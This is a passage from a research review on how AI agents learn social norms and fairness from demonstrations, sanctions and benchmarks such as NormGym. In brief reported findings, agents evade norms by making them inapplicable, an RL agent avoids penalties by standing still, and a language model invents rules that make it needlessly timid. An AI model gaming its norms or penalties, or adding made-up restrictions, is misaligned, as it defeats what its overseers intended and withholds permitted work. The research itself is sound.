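### Combining rules and rewards

Several researchers have since combined the two approaches. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, compare their learner to a child who watches well-behaved adults. The learner infers a separate reward function for each norm and an activation function that determines how much each norm counts in a given context. At a simulated party, for example, a robot waiter should approach guests who want a drink and avoid those who do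 not.

This comes closer to a conditional preference than a single β does. One reward function could depend on how many sweets Anna gets and another on how equal the shares are, with the second applying only where other children share too. But the learner would have to see Anna both in a class where other children share and in one where they don't. Guo and colleagues also assume that the agent's own actions do not affect the context, whereas a child who stops sharing may lead others to stop.

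*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) uses temporal logic rules that describe the overall aims of a task to help a simulated robot arm infer better rewards from fewer demonstrations. The rules are an input to the learning, so somebody has to know them beforehand.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, places a supervisor that reasons with explicit norms over an agent that learns by trial and error. The thesis also identifies "norm avoidance", in which the agent gets around the norms, for instance by creating a situation where an inconvenient norm no longer applies. People do this too, as the Ik did by hunting in secret.

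### Writing inequity aversion in by hand

Designers can avoid the problem of inference altogether by deciding for themselves what an agent should care about. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues added the Fehr–Schmidt penalties to the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared world. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, describe the method and test it again. Each of N agents maximises:

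uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards, which count for less as they get older. The total is necessary because the reward at a single moment is weak evidence of who is ahead.

The two penalties have different effects. In a game called Clean Up, agents earn rewards by eating apples, but apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. A dislike of being ahead leads agents to take a share of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if agents leave some uneaten, a dislike of being behind gives agents a reason to punish greedy ones by firing a beam at them. In the new tests, these agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and as a group they lost far more than they earned.

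Hughes's agents need to know the other agents' rewards, but nobody can observe a real person's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what happened to it, then use what it had learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. A child does something similar after tasting a sweet and assuming that Ben enjoys his just as much.

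In Clean Up with five agents, agents that relied on their own predictions of one another's rewards sometimes did better than agents that saw the true rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When agents saw the true rewards and strongly disliked being better off than others, they stopped eating. Agents that relied on their own predictions, including predictions of each agent's future rewards, each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The most productive group, whose agents simply valued one another's rewards, produced somewhat more, but its poorest agent got nothing.

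The method has limits. When agents could see only part of the map, the inequity-averse ones stopped cooperating because they reacted to inequalities that did not exist. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others, the agents still shared the apples fairly evenly, without accounting for who valued them more.

A designer who sets α and β by hand knows exactly what the agent values, so there is no risk of mistaking spite for fairness. But the designer has also decided what counts as fair. Mohamed and colleagues adjusted the weights for each game and group size, and selected those that made the group productive or spread its rewards evenly. The weights would stay the same whether the agents had to share with children in Dakar or in Boston.

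## An experiment that trained AI agents on the sharing of two groups

An agent that learned its weights from the people around it could, in principle, share differently in Dakar and in Boston. Oliveira, Li and colleagues tried a small version of this with two groups of adults in the USA. Their 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, presented the method as a way for AI to acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes." The version published in PLOS ONE in December 2025 adds a second test and makes a weaker claim, that agents can learn "culturally-typical behaviors and values."

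### A short path and a long one

Participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two chefs worked in separate halves of the kitchen. A chef earned 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, fetching a bowl, filling it with soup and delivering it. The chef on the left had onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right had to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef could help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this took time away from making soup. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and both chefs' scores stayed on the screen.

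Participants played three rounds. In the first and third, they had the short path, and the other chef, which they did not know was a bot, called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, participants had the long path. The bot left onions on the bridge for a random half of them and left none for the rest.

The researchers recruited 300 adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They paid each person two dollars, regardless of how many soups the person delivered. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the USA as more concerned with the welfare of the group.

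### How much the two groups shared

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup (about one for every four soups), and White participants shared 0.14 (about one for every seven). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the differences within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, which combine to about 0.24, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (0.10 / 0.24).

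Group membership accounts for roughly 4% of the variation between people. In the preprint, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8%. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time. But sharing cannot have followed a bell curve, because the standard deviations are larger than the averages and nobody can share a negative amount. Many people probably shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot, in which case the average does not describe a typical participant.

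The groups also differed in gender. Women made up 52% of the Latino participants and 78% of the White ones, and men shared more than women. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of gender as double the difference between the groups. If that means men shared 0.20 more onions per soup, the gender imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.05, half of the one they found. They report that Latino participants still shared significantly more after they controlled for gender, age and politics, so gender doesn't fully explain the difference between the human groups. But the agents learned from the players' behaviour without these controls, so the agent trained on Latino players also learned from a group with a higher proportion of men.

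Participants the bot had helped in the second round shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while those it had not helped shared about as much as before. By the third round, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

The people who received help may have concluded that sharing was the normal way to play. They may also have wanted to repay the other chef, if they thought they had the same partner throughout. Either way, how much they shared depended on what someone else had done, which is consistent with a conditional preference. The agents could not learn this because the researchers trained them only on the first round, before anyone had seen another chef share.

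### From onions to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into short traces. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. They trained one agent on the Latino players' traces and another on the White players' traces. For comparison, they also trained a fully altruistic agent that shares every onion and a non-altruistic agent that shares none.

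These totals are hard to reconcile with the averages. The 2,482 onions that players put in their own pots were enough for at most 827 soups, so players overall shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, far more than either group's average. One possible reason is that a player who gives away every onion delivers no soup, so the number of onions shared per soup can't be calculated. If the researchers left such players out or counted them as zero, the averages would not reflect how much some of the most generous people shared.

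The experiment used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network in place of the usual weighted sum. The network takes 18 numbers that describe the current situation and returns a single reward. Ten give the chef's position and the direction the chef is facing, and four track progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion. The last four are yes-or-no facts: whether an onion is on the bridge, whether onions are in the pot, whether the chef is holding an onion, and whether the other chef is holding one.

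Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot, as one would expect in a game about making soup. The Latino players' function assigned a higher value than the White players' to onions on the bridge and onions held by the other chef.

The 18 numbers leave out the scores and the calls for help, both of which participants could see. A player might have shared because the other chef was 30 points behind. Some players might have shared only when the other chef asked, much as the BaYaka owe food to whoever asks for it. In either case, the algorithm would have had to attribute the sharing to something else.

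### Six new kitchens

To compare the reward functions, the researchers calculated a "sharing ratio":

sharing ratio = average reward per step on the way to the bridge / average reward per step on the way to the pot

The researchers first rescaled the rewards so that they could compare different reward functions. They then divided the average reward for steps towards the bridge by the average reward for steps towards the pot. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, for example, the ratio is 0.8. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the agent trained on Latino players, the agent trained on White players and the non-altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because its reward function gave value to some things that happen on both trips, such as holding an onion.

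The ratio describes what an agent values and is not a count of onions. According to the University of Washington's announcement, the agent trained on Latino players also gave away more onions when it played.

The researchers then moved the onions, the counters and the chef's starting position to create six new kitchens, and tested the same reward functions without further training. In three of these kitchens, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it, as in the original. In one, it took about the same number, and in two it took more. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

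This is weaker evidence than six separate confirmations, because all six results come from the same two reward functions. A function that puts more value on an onion being on the bridge will tend to favour sharing in any kitchen that has a bridge. No people played in the new kitchens, so we don't know whether Latino and White players would still differ there, or by how much.

The researchers also trained only one reward function on each group, so some of the difference between the two functions could be due to chance in training or in who took part. They could check this by shuffling the labels "Latino" and "White" among the 300 players and retraining many times. If the shuffled groups often produced a gap as large as the real one, the real gap would be little evidence of a cultural difference.

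Training on more than one kitchen would also have given more reason to expect the rewards to transfer. Sufficiently varied environments help a learner identify a reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such environments can guarantee transfer even when the learner has not fully identified the reward, but this guarantee does not cover agents that learned from a single kitchen.

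### A donation problem

The second test was meant to have little in common with the first. At each of 100 steps, an agent with some money could keep it or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent started with 5 units and the poorer one with 2. At every step, each agent lost either 1 unit (80% probability) or 2 units (20%). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent received 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one received 2.

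The agent therefore has little to spare, since its income averages 1.25 units per step and its expenses average 1.2. The other agent falls behind by nearly one unit per step, so the first agent could not support them both for long.

The reward functions from the kitchen don't include money, so the researchers matched their features to the new task by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They kept the values of these two features, scaled so that "I have the resource" was worth 1, and dropped the other features. They also added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's own balance fell to zero. The agents then learned a policy for these rewards by trial and error over 100,000 practice rounds.

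The agent gets 2 less reward on a step when it has nothing, because it loses the reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 1. Giving a unit to a partner who has nothing keeps that partner above zero for about one step, which is worth the weight w to the agent. If later rewards count as much as present ones, the agent gains by giving when 2p is less than w, where p is the probability that the gift will later leave the agent with nothing for a step.

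| Agent | Weight on the other agent having something (w) | Gives if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% |
| Trained on Latino players | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Trained on White players | 0.08 | 4% |
| Non-altruistic | 0 | Never |

As expected from these weights, the agent trained on Latino players donated more often than the one trained on White players. Both agents tended to donate more when their own balance was high and the other agent's had run out. The results held when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the probabilities of the expenses.

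Much of this result depends on how the researchers matched the features. They matched "other agent has onion" with "onions in pot", although its natural counterpart, "agent has onion", was among the 18 numbers. Onions in the pot are close to earning points, so players had a strong reason to value them whether or not they cared about having more than the other chef. With a different match, the weight on the other agent could have been larger or smaller.

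It is also unclear what the weight measures. Each trace stops when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. If the other chef is holding an onion during a trace, it must have come from an earlier gift or from the bot's own trip to the store. The algorithm may therefore have picked up a side effect of sharing rather than the players' concern for the other chef. The weight for Latino players is more than three times the weight for White players, but Latino players shared only about 1.7 times as much. The weights therefore don't show that one group cares three times as much about other people.

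No humans played the donation problem. Oliveira and colleagues say that people should play it, and that the agents would be culturally misaligned if Latino and White participants did not differ as the agents did. They mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If describing a game differently can change how people share, their behaviour in a cooking game may not reliably predict how they would give money.

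### Having something and having more

The kitchen gave one player an unfair advantage, and the researchers suggest that the learned rewards may implicitly capture a concern for fairness. But the features record only whether each chef has something, not who has more. In the donation problem, the agent trained on Latino players assigns the same value of 1.27 to having 15 units while the other player has 1, to both having 8, and to having 1 while the other has 15. The Fehr–Schmidt formula, with α and β both set to 0.5, gives these outcomes values of 8, 8 and −6.

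This agent would accept every split in the inequity game, because accepting 1–4, 1–1 or 4–1 is worth 1.27 each time and refusing leaves both sides with nothing. It would show neither of the two aversions, whereas even four-year-olds in Boston refuse 1–4 more often than 1–1.

The agent gives when it is well off and the other agent is poor, because a gift is then unlikely to leave it short and because a single unit immediately helps a partner only if the partner has nothing. Somebody who only watched it donate might not guess this, since a person who disliked being ahead would give at the same times. Offering the agent a free choice between 1–1 and 4–1 would reveal the difference, since it would have no preference.

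The neural network that learned from the kitchen is more flexible than the two weights. For example, it could assign more value to the other chef's onion when the player's own pot is full. But without the scores it could not represent which chef was ahead, so it could not have detected a player's wish to even up the scores.

### A tendency or a norm

Nothing in the training marked any act as required or forbidden. The bot asked for help but did not protest when a player ignored it, and nobody praised a player who shared. The researchers labelled some traces "altruistic", but the label described where the onion went, not whether that was right. A newcomer can use three kinds of evidence (behaviour, reactions and commentary), but the agents received only behaviour.

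The agents could therefore learn how often a group shared, but not whether its members thought they should share. They also have no expectations about how others should behave, so they would not object to a selfish chef the way three-year-olds object to a puppet that plays a game incorrectly.

Even the players may not have been following a norm of their group. Each one played alone with a bot and never saw how other Latino or White participants behaved. Some may have shared because a norm they grew up with seemed to apply, others out of goodwill or because points worth no money were easy to give up. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not beliefs or intentions, and that the gap between the groups might have been different if players had earned money for each soup. The game also offered one obvious way to be generous, and they expect that real situations will often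 be less clear.

All the demonstrators were adults, with an average age of about 31. That is reasonable, since children learn from adults too, but the comparison with childhood is only an analogy because the experiment included no children and did not test whether the agents learn as children do. A child watches a few people for years and gets corrected, while each agent learned from one minute of play from each of more than a hundred strangers.

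### Why not just copy the players

The researchers accept that an agent trained to mimic each group would also have reproduced the difference in sharing. They prefer IRL for its transfer to new situations and because people can inspect the reward for each feature, both routinely and after something has gone wrong.

The researchers did not train a mimic for comparison, so the experiment does not show how large the first advantage is. A mimic would need help to get from onions to money, but so did the IRL agents. If the researchers had specified by hand that leaving an onion on the bridge corresponds to donating a unit, each version of the mimic could have donated at its group's rate of sharing, and the Latino version would again have given more. But it would not have given less when its own balance was low. An agent that works out its actions from a reward can make this adjustment, which is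 the study's best evidence that the approach does more than copy.

The second reason is stronger than it may look, because a designer can see from the two weights in the donation problem that neither reflects any concern for inequality, and could add a feature for who has more. Finding the same gap in a mimic would take many test cases. The weights are easy to read, though, because the researchers chose the features themselves. They point out that features a network learned on its own might transfer better but be harder to interpret.

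Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, expects the method to scale. In the University of Washington's announcement, he suggests that a company could use a larger and more varied set of data to fit a model to a culture before releasing it there. Such data would help with the small samples and the single game, but an agent still couldn't learn about scores, requests or disapproval if its features left them out.

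### Related work in 2026

There seems to be no direct follow-up yet, but several studies from 2026 address parts of the problem. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much somebody cares about it. Their method learns a reward function for each named value and then a set of weights for each agent:

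R = w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + …

In the kitchen, R₁ might stand for making soup and R₂ for keeping the scores equal. Two people could then agree on what equality is but weigh it differently, which a single reward function for each group cannot express. Someone still has to name the values beforehand, and the researchers have tested the method only in simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a city.

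People within a group can differ in more than their weights. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. They sorted the players by how their contributions changed over time, then used a form of IRL that lets a person switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention. Some players cooperated throughout and others never did, but 21.4% often switched between the two. A reward function fitted to the average of such a group would describe a steady, moderately generous person, which may not fit anyone in it. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of earlier experiments in which 61.3% of players contributed more or less depending on what others gave. If the cooking game is similar,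 training on the first round alone left out how most people respond to what others give.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) introduces a dataset of what people say, rather than how they behave, drawn from more than 700 people in four cultures. Members of each community chose the situations, such as ones involving family, and participants stated which principles and values should guide a response. The paper concludes that researchers have to establish who belongs to a community and also sample the variety within it. That is hard to do with 110 people who share only the label "Latino".

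*CRISP* (2026) trains a model to score how well a response suits a particular culture, and uses the scores as rewards for language models. The scenarios contain unstated norms, so a language model must recognise which norm applies to respond well. The scores are closer to disapproval than anything in the kitchen was, because they rate how appropriate a response is. But a team of AI agents wrote the scenarios, so the norms in them are only as accurate as those agents' understanding of each culture.

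## Learning a hidden norm from sanctions and from other people's conduct

The agents in the cooking game never saw anybody object to a selfish chef, so they could not distinguish what a group forbids from what its members rarely do. Suppose a newcomer to Anna's class watches five children who each have six sweets and give away three. The class may have a rule that shares must be equal, or a looser rule that everyone must give something, which these five exceeded. If another child then gives away one sweet and somebody objects, the looser rule becomes unlikely, because that child obeyed it.

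### How much one sanction can tell a learner

Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of one candidate rule over another by the observation's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. Suppose that under the equal-split rule, 90% of children split equally, 10% give one sweet, and somebody objects to 80% of these breaches. Under the looser rule, 80% of children still split equally, 20% give one sweet, and somebody objects to 5% of the one-sweet offers for an unrelated reason.

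| What the newcomer sees | Probability under the equal-split rule | Probability under the looser rule | Odds of the equal-split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal split | 0.9 | 0.8 | × 1.125 |
| One sweet given, somebody objects | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | × 8 |
| One sweet given, nobody objects | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | × 0.105 |

If the newcomer starts out thinking the two rules are equally likely, five equal splits raise the probability of the equal-split rule from 50% to 64%. A single objection to a stingy split would instead raise it from 50% to 89%, as much as 18 equal splits would. The stingy act alone halves the odds of the equal-split rule, because such acts are rarer where a rule forbids them, but the objection then multiplies those odds by 16.

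Silence is strong evidence in this class only because people there usually object to breaches. If they objected to just one breach in ten, silence after a stingy act would barely change the relative odds of the rules.

Compliance can also be strong evidence when it requires a sacrifice that few people would otherwise make. If only half the children would split equally under the looser rule, each equal split would multiply the odds of the stricter rule by 1.8, and five would multiply them by about 19. The newcomer therefore needs some idea of what people would do without the rule in order to learn from compliance.

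### Noticing what nobody does

Some machine methods use this idea to infer hidden prohibitions solely from demonstrations by experts who obey them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two, by Scobee and Sastry (2019) and Malik and colleagues (2021).

The maximum-entropy formula shows why this can work. Suppose three paths across a school are equally good, and the learner watches ten people, none of whom takes the one through the courtyard. If all three paths were open, each person would have a two-thirds chance of avoiding the courtyard. If the courtyard is forbidden, that chance is 1. The ten walks are therefore 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely with a prohibition as without one. But if the courtyard path is worth two units of reward less than the others, people would take it only about 6% of the time even without a prohibition, so a prohibition makes the same ten walks only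 1.9 times as likely.

This calculation assumes that the learner already knows what people want. If it has to infer both what they want and what is prohibited, it faces the ambiguity of IRL again, since people who avoid the courtyard may just dislike it.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole community. Its simulated agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory, and some have the job of cleaning the river. The possible rules are prohibitions, such as not picking apples in another agent's territory, and obligations with a deadline, such as paying the cleaner within 30 steps. Because an obligation can depend on what happened earlier, this approach can represent norms that a reward based only on the current state cannot.

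Each agent assumes that everyone follows the same rules and already knows them. After every action it sees, it raises the probability of rules that would make the action more likely and lowers that of the others. An agent that walks past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory provides evidence of a rule, because it has given up something it wants. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption of shared rules is not always true, but it lets the learner combine evidence from all the agents without working out what each one believes.

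What an agent has learned then affects what it values:

value of an action = own reward − Σ (probability of a rule × cost of breaking it)

The sum covers the rules that the action would break. If getting an apple adds 1 and breaking the territory rule subtracts 3, taking a neighbour's apple is worth 0.4 to an agent that gives the rule a 20% probability, and −0.5 to one that gives it 50%. To save computation, the agents in the experiments instead either obeyed every rule whose probability exceeded a threshold, or sampled a set of rules according to their probabilities and obeyed those for a while.

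These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. The norms also survived as experienced agents "died" and newcomers replaced them, and groups whose members started with different beliefs could settle on a shared set of norms. The agents learned quickly partly because they started with a reasonably accurate model of their world and a fixed space of possible rules. A learner that also had to invent the possible rules would presumably need much more experience.

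The model comes closer to Bicchieri's account of a norm than one with a fixed β. It captures the empirical expectation, because an agent that sees others break a rule becomes less confident that people follow it and so has less reason to follow it itself. But the model does not represent what others approve of, so an agent could not distinguish a rule that people enforce from a custom they all happen to keep.

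### Agents that punish one another

Sanctions supply that missing information, and several experiments let agents impose them. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) placed agents in a world with a poisonous berry whose effects are delayed, so an agent that falls ill cannot easily tell which meal caused it. The agents learned to avoid the berry more easily when eating it was taboo and other agents punished it, because punishment is easier to connect with the meal.

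The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" made the agents learn to punish and to comply faster and more reliably. A later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports that it also raised the agents' overall returns. The silly rule probably helps because a second taboo gives agents more chances to discover that punishment follows a breach, and what they learn carries over to the harmful berry. The 2020 paper found the advantage in the middle stages of learning, so a group that had already mastered enforcement might do better without the silly rule.

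The researchers decided what was taboo in these experiments, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents decide in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent could fire a beam that froze another agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it for a while. Every agent could see every such punishment. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what an agent is doing. An agent earned a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval and received a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when it did not.

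In one game, agents planted red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but all of them did better if the group chose one colour. Agents with classifiers usually came to agree on a colour and earned more in total than agents without them, but they did not punish any less. In a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, those with classifiers punished more.

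Some groups settled on blue, although no agent preferred it. After a few chance punishments early on, the classifiers learned to classify blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it on each other. Children seem harder to sway, since a video that praised punishing equal sharers did not persuade them to punish equal sharers themselves. The classifier has no built-in standard for what deserves punishment, so it will learn a useless or unfair norm as readily as a good one.

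The classifier also counts it as approval whenever an agent could have punished another and did not. In a class where people object to only one breach in ten, such a learner would classify the behaviour as acceptable and avoid punishing it. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed period, because otherwise the group's gains soon faded. This is possibly because once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier receives no more examples of punishment and loses what it had learned about the rule.

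Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers but worse than agents that saw every punishment. A child who hears about other people's scoldings would likewise have more evidence than one who knows only about the scoldings they witness.

People may learn more than a list of punishable acts. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations can infer general rules of enforcement and apply them to violations they have not seen. Vinitsky's agents do not separately represent how severe a penalty should be or who may impose it.

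### NormGym: fifty rules nobody could know in advance

Language models have already learned a lot about human norms from their training text, so it is hard to tell whether they can learn a new one. NormGym avoids this by using 50 arbitrary rules. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café with six to ten agents, and has to reach a counter or a seat and then leave. Twelve rules concern access, such as leaving only by the left door. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven govern who gets what, such as assigning seats by shirt colour.

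The newcomer can physically break any rule, but if it does, a red cross marks it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. Other agents get the same mark, and at least one of them ignores the rule so that the newcomer can see violations. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and writes down its current theory of the rule at each step. It then uses its final theory, which it can no longer revise, in three tests in the café and three in another building. In these tests, the shortest route to its goals always breaks the rule.

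| Newcomer | Finished without a violation, café | Finished without a violation, new building | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human player for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

These three models had little trouble with the errands. GPT-5.6 Sol had difficulty identifying the rules, but mostly followed those it identified. Four smaller open models almost never finished without breaking a rule.

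The human figure overstates how well people do. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 rules, so each rule had about four players, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each rule. If every player had a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed about 88% of the time, so the average player may have done no better than Claude Opus 5. The figure does show that people could solve the tasks, which is all the researchers wanted to check.

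Newer models have appeared since these tests, but there seems to be no published NormGym score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on other tasks are a poor guide to whether a model will learn a hidden norm, because it can do the errands well and still miss the rule, as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did.

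Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each under one rule. Without penalties, one version reached every goal in the café but usually broke the rule. With penalties, it reached only 10.7% of its goals and stood still for more than half its steps. Alcaraz warns that penalising violations does not guarantee what an agent learns, and this agent seems to have learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing.

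### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other people's

The models improved their theories most after breaking a rule themselves, less after seeing others break one, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept breaking rules but learned little more from it.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must keep a certain distance from agents in other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents came closer than that 173 times without receiving a red cross. Every violation in NormGym draws an immediate sanction, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the theory. The model gave it up only when it was itself penalised.

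Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. A newcomer trying to obey learns from a sanction that its theory is wrong or incomplete, whereas most compliant moves by others fit several theories. How the models received the evidence may also have contributed. The newcomer read about its own sanctions in the prompt but saw other agents' sanctions only as red crosses in the picture. Its memory held only the last ten steps and up to five older ones that involved a sanction, so it lost most of what it had seen others do without penalty. To measure how much this matters, the researchers could describe everybody's sanctions in the same words and keep a running count of unpunished moves.

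People seem to use the evidence differently. Most of the human players said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes. Two- and three-year-olds can also learn a rule by watching an adult correct someone else.

The models also inferred rules that did not exist, as three-year-olds do after seeing a stranger play with junk. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, and 43% of them had no basis in the real one. For example, it correctly worked out that a queue had to bend left, but then added a required exit route and areas to avoid. These extra rules don't necessarily cause violations, but they can make a newcomer needlessly timid.

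Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded by copying what others did. They took eight rules that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. Nobody received a sanction for behaving differently. The model still scored 100% on six rules but did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. In one of these two cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

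This suggests the model usually distinguishes a common habit from a norm. But the test included only rules the model had already mastered, and a habit might cause more confusion where the evidence for the real rule is weaker.

### Whether training helps

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. They tried four kinds of exercise: picking the right rule from a list, choosing a permissible action, judging whether another agent's move broke the rule, and a mixture of the last two.

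The exercises improved the skills they trained. For example, practice in judging moves raised the model's accuracy at that task from 53.4% to 79.9% on rules it had not seen, but the model trained this way still never finished the full game without a violation. The mixed training did best, raising the success rate from zero to 13.7%, or 7 successes in 51 attempts (17 rules with three tests each). Even with mixed training, the model barely revised its theories when it saw how others behaved or what happened to them.

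A model of this size was probably a poor candidate for training, since the larger models performed far better at the start than it did at the end. The result shows that a model can learn to judge individual moves without learning to work out a rule from scratch, but training a stronger model might not fail in the same way.

### Norms in a group chat

Models can do better with conduct alone if they look for a norm. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave eight models fictional group chats whose members followed an unstated norm, then had each model write the next message. In one kind of group, friends respond to bad news with a practical next step rather than sympathy. The conversation ends before anybody can react to the model's message.

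When the researchers only asked for the next message, the models followed the norm in an average of 33.2% of the 38 chats. When they also mentioned that there might be a repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, but GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

So at least two models could infer a norm from other people's conduct without seeing any sanctions. But unlike three-year-olds, they needed prompting to treat that conduct as evidence of how they should behave themselves.

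The lack of a hint cannot explain the NormGym results, because models there had to state a theory of the norm at every step. The kind of norm may matter more. A preference for short answers or dry humour is familiar from countless conversations, unlike a queue that zigzags to the left. The researchers had also checked that the demonstrations in the chats were clear, whereas the newcomer in the café had to pick out the relevant behaviour from everything else going on.

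Gemini's scores warrant some caution. Winiarek and colleagues used an earlier Gemini model to discard chats in which a generic reply would fit the norm, which probably lowered Gemini's score without the hint. They also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge all the replies.

### Principles from 3,456 crossings

Alternatively, researchers can extract the norms from behaviour and give them to a model in words. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50, while a collision leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. Ninety-six adults played 3,456 rounds in pairs.

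The researchers sorted the rounds by the two players' combined score and looked for what distinguished good rounds from bad ones. They arrived at three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** It should become clear early on who will cross first. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted outcomes, −Σ p · log₂ p. This is about 1.58 when "pedestrian first", "vehicle first" and "collision" are equally likely, and 0.57 when one of them has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
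- **Value alignment.** One player should press ahead while the other yields. Each player's behaviour at a given moment corresponds to an angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic), and in good rounds the two angles soon add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player who is closer or faster should usually go first. The vehicle also gets some priority because it loses less in a collision.

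Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so they trained small networks to copy the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had 24 new participants play against the networks. With the principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic prompt, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. Much of the improvement over the basic prompt seems to come from avoiding collisions. The combined score was only 12% higher with the principles than with a prompt that simply made the model averse to collisions.

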